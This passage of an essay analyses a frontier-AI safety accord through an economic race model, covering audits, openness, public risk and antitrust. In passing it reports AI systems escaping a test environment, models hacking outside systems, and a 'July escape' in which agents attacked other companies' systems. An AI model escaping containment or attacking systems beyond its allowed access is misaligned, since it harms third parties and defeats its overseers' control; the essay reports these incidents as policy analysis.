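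The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption, and Gan also tries 25%. A common rule would then cut the chance to 3.8%. The shared danger becomes the larger cause of the gap on average, and the contest explains 44% of it instead of 65%. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk in surveys is lower still, at 5 to 10%, although those estimates aren't specifically for a race at full speed. Below about 12% the model breaks down, because labs would go faster than the assumed 50% even if there were no prize to win. So the exact split between the two causes isn't very reliable. The finding that labs do better under a common rule is more robust, since it holds at both 75% and 25%.

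### Better audits, faster labs

The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so a lab that arrives a month sooner gains as much as before. Gan treats the audits as a push towards more safety work and asks how the labs would respond. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, far more than the accord requires, the danger would fall. The labs would then have less reason to go slowly and would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. By Gan's formulas, they would finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 53.6%, a real improvement but a small part of what a common rule achieves.

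Or suppose that audits made the same safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%, but they speed up, which makes it 66%. In the cases Gan tries, this speedup cancels between a quarter and a third of the extra safety.

Audits do poorly in the model because it treats them only as a boost to safety research. It can't represent an auditor who notices that an AI system has escaped its test environment and gets the company to shut it down. Gan concedes that the model can't be used to judge how well the monitoring works. An accord that prevented incidents like those of the summer would be worth having, but it would not change the speed the labs had already chosen.

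If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% on its own, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A company with investors won't accept that for long, even if its managers are willing.

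Complete openness slows the race much more. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A lab that did more research would bring forward everyone's arrival and increase everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it would weigh speed against danger as a common rule would require. Gan finds that the labs would then choose the same slow pace without being told to.

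In practice, openness would fall short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start for that long, and a lab that keeps some research private can still use it to race. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out people who would use published methods to do harm. A lab that knows it is ahead would refuse to share its research, for the same reason it refuses an equal split.

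### Owners and staff

Gan's common rule counts only the labs' payoffs, but the people affected by such rules want different things, even inside the companies.

An owner's view of the rule depends on what else they own. In the worked example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and prefers racing to an equal split. But an investor with the same stake in both developers prefers the rule, whoever is ahead, because the two developers together are worth 90 under the rule and 70 in a race. Large funds that own shares in most of the industry therefore have a reason to support a rule that the leader's founders would reject. This shared interest makes agreement easier, but it is also the kind that worries competition lawyers.

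Staff who hold shares in one company gain from its lead, but they would also be harmed by a disaster, and they see the warning signs first. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The accord might have helped, since a team that reports to independent directors can bypass the executives. But the team's members still depend on the company for their pay, and none of the four layers protects an employee who takes a warning outside the company.

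### Smaller developers and customers

In the accord, the six signatories claim to speak for everyone "training and deploying frontier models", a much larger group, as Crowell & Moring note. The six will write the standards at their regular meetings. If Congress later made those standards law, smaller developers would have to obey rules their largest competitors had drafted. An auditor, an internal safety team and an independent board committee also cost a company with 50 employees far more, relative to its income, than they cost Google.

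Developers who let anyone download their models would struggle to meet the first layer's requirement to monitor a model while people use it, because they can't monitor copies running on other people's machines. Read literally, that requirement would push them out of the business or towards closed models. Gan's result suggests that something would be lost if they left, because shared findings reduce the incentive to race. But once copies of a model have spread, they can't be recalled if the model turns out to be dangerous.

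A limit on research would give customers much more capacity to use existing models, but it would delay better models by years. In Gan's model, the common rule raises customers' share of computing power from 45% to about 95%. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain on balance.

### A public that can only lose

We can add a third party to the worked example: the public, which gets no part of the prize but loses 1,000 in a disaster, ten times the value of the prize. We can also add a stricter rule, which cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but delays the prize so much that it is worth only 85. These numbers are again invented.

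| | Chance of disaster | Both developers together | Public | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 70 | −300 | −230 |
| Original rule | 10% | 90 | −100 | −10 |
| Stricter rule | 1% | 84 | −10 | 74 |
| Nobody builds it | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developers like the original rule best and benefit from it, but it would leave the world worse off than if nobody had built anything. The stricter rule is the best of the four when everyone is counted. It is better than the original rule if the public stands to lose more than 65, which is less than the prize itself. A legislator behind a veil of ignorance that covered the public as well as the developers would also pick the stricter rule.

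If only the public could vote, it would choose that nobody builds the AI, however small its loss, because it has nothing to gain. Real members of the public are also patients, workers and customers, who could benefit from a safe AI. Suppose a safe AI is worth 200 to them, or 170 if it arrives late under the stricter rule. The public then expects 158 from the stricter rule, 80 from the original one and −160 from the race. So people who disagree about a permanent ban may agree about the danger but disagree about how much of the benefit will reach them.

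A payment to the public, as in a windfall clause, could also change the public's mind. Under the stricter rule, the winner would have to pay about 10 to make up for the public's expected loss. The developers would keep 74 between them, still more than the 70 they expect from racing. Under the original rule, the payment would have to be 111, more than the whole prize. The developers can therefore compensate the public only for a small risk. Even then, the public receives the money only if there is no disaster, so it would not help the people a disaster would harm.

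The developers can choose the original rule over the stricter one without asking the public. Both would sign it and could honestly call it safer than racing, but it would impose an expected loss of 100 on people who had no say in the decision.

### When slowing down counts as a cartel

Competition law gives some of these outsiders a way to object. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of any claimed benefits.

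Agreements to limit output belong to the per se group. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might condemn it without considering whether it improved safety. The law firm Holland & Knight sees the same risk in pacing, which a court could treat as an agreement to restrict the quantity, quality or pace of production.

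Four consumers sued the leading developers on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone else in the country who does. They argue that slower progress reduces what a subscription is worth, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. They oppose the "shortcut" of "collective restraint" but don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

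By Gan's numbers, the restraint they accept would achieve about a quarter as much as the restraint they oppose. But they have a point about who decides. The example above shows that developers left to themselves would choose the wrong rule, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can take part in the decision.

The companies would probably argue that safety justifies the agreement. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which argued that its ethics code forbade competitive bidding because price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction.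 Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a losing defendant pays triple damages and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

The antitrust risk depends on how the agreement works. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. Felstead sees little danger in it if each lab decides for itself. Hiring a common auditor is riskier, because a failed test at one company would still stop work at another, and a formal agreement is riskiest. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. A lawyer would therefore advise the companies to sign something vague and voluntary, which is roughly what they did at the White House. Crowell & Moring warn that even under that accord, the regular meetings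 to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers a safe harbour, protecting some joint research and standard-setting from per se treatment. Companies that notify the government of a venture also face only actual damages, not triple. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. It suits labs that want to study safety together, but a promise to do less research fits awkwardly under a law about joint research. The firm contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable. A court would treat the second much more favourably, but in Gan's model that agreement would leave the labs racing at least as fast as before.

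There are three main proposals for reform, and they give outsiders very different amounts of say:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share the enforcement of competition law, could publish guidance on when a pause would get the rule of reason. They have opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several of the submissions ask for protection for safety work.
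- The government could grant an exemption. Amodei has asked it to mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, already sits on the White House task force that meets the companies, though his presence wouldn't stop a private plaintiff.
- Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross a dangerous threshold. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anybody, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

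In June, Felstead called the last option the cleanest but the least likely in the near term. The bills that members of Congress have put forward since then make it look more likely. It is the only one of the three in which the people a disaster would harm have a say in the terms, through the legislators they elect. With a waiver, the companies would still choose the terms. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI labs and argues for a narrow one, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion.

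### Incumbents who mean what they say

The writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz are among the critics who argue that rules like these protect the companies already in front. Much in the accord and the pacing proposals supports them. The largest companies would write the standards, compliance costs burden small companies most, and a limit that applies equally to everybody keeps companies in their current order. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the matter, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

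Gan's model may worry the critics more, because it gives incumbents a respectable reason to want fewer competitors. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs racing, 75% with three and 81% with four, since each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

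The same three economists argue that firms can sincerely want binding rules while they race. That sounds like hypocrisy, but the payoffs in Gan's model show how it can be true. Put the value of the race to each of the three labs at 100. The formulas then give these values:

| What the labs do | Value to a lab |
|---|---|
| All three race | 100 |
| All three obey the common rule | 332 |
| One lab races while the other two obey | 469 to the one that races, 113 to each of the others |

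In the model, every lab would be more than three times better off under a rule that bound them all, but each would break the rule if it could get away with it. By this table, even an entirely sincere company would call for a law while training a bigger model. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gain from the rule shrinks to about 19%, so sincerity becomes a little harder to assume. The model also treats the three labs as level, whereas a lab that privately knew it was well ahead could call for a rule in public while hoping that nobody passed it.

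So the companies' conduct in the race is weak evidence of their motives, and their motives don't settle whether a rule is good. Companies can sincerely support a rule that makes the world safer but also keeps newcomers out. Its drafters can lower that barrier by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier, letting outsiders write the standards, and giving the rule an expiry date so that it doesn't outlast its purpose.

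Whether the number of labs also needs a limit depends on how each lab contributes to the danger, and Gan considers two possibilities. If the total danger depends only on how fast the industry moves, a common rule works equally well with three labs or ten, and a company that supports the rule has no safety argument for keeping others out. If each lab brings its own danger, more labs mean more risk even when all of them obey. The July escape, in which one company's agents attacked other companies' systems, looks more like the second case. An incumbent that uses this argument to defend a closed group should have to show that it applies to the particular newcomer, and someone outside the group should judge.
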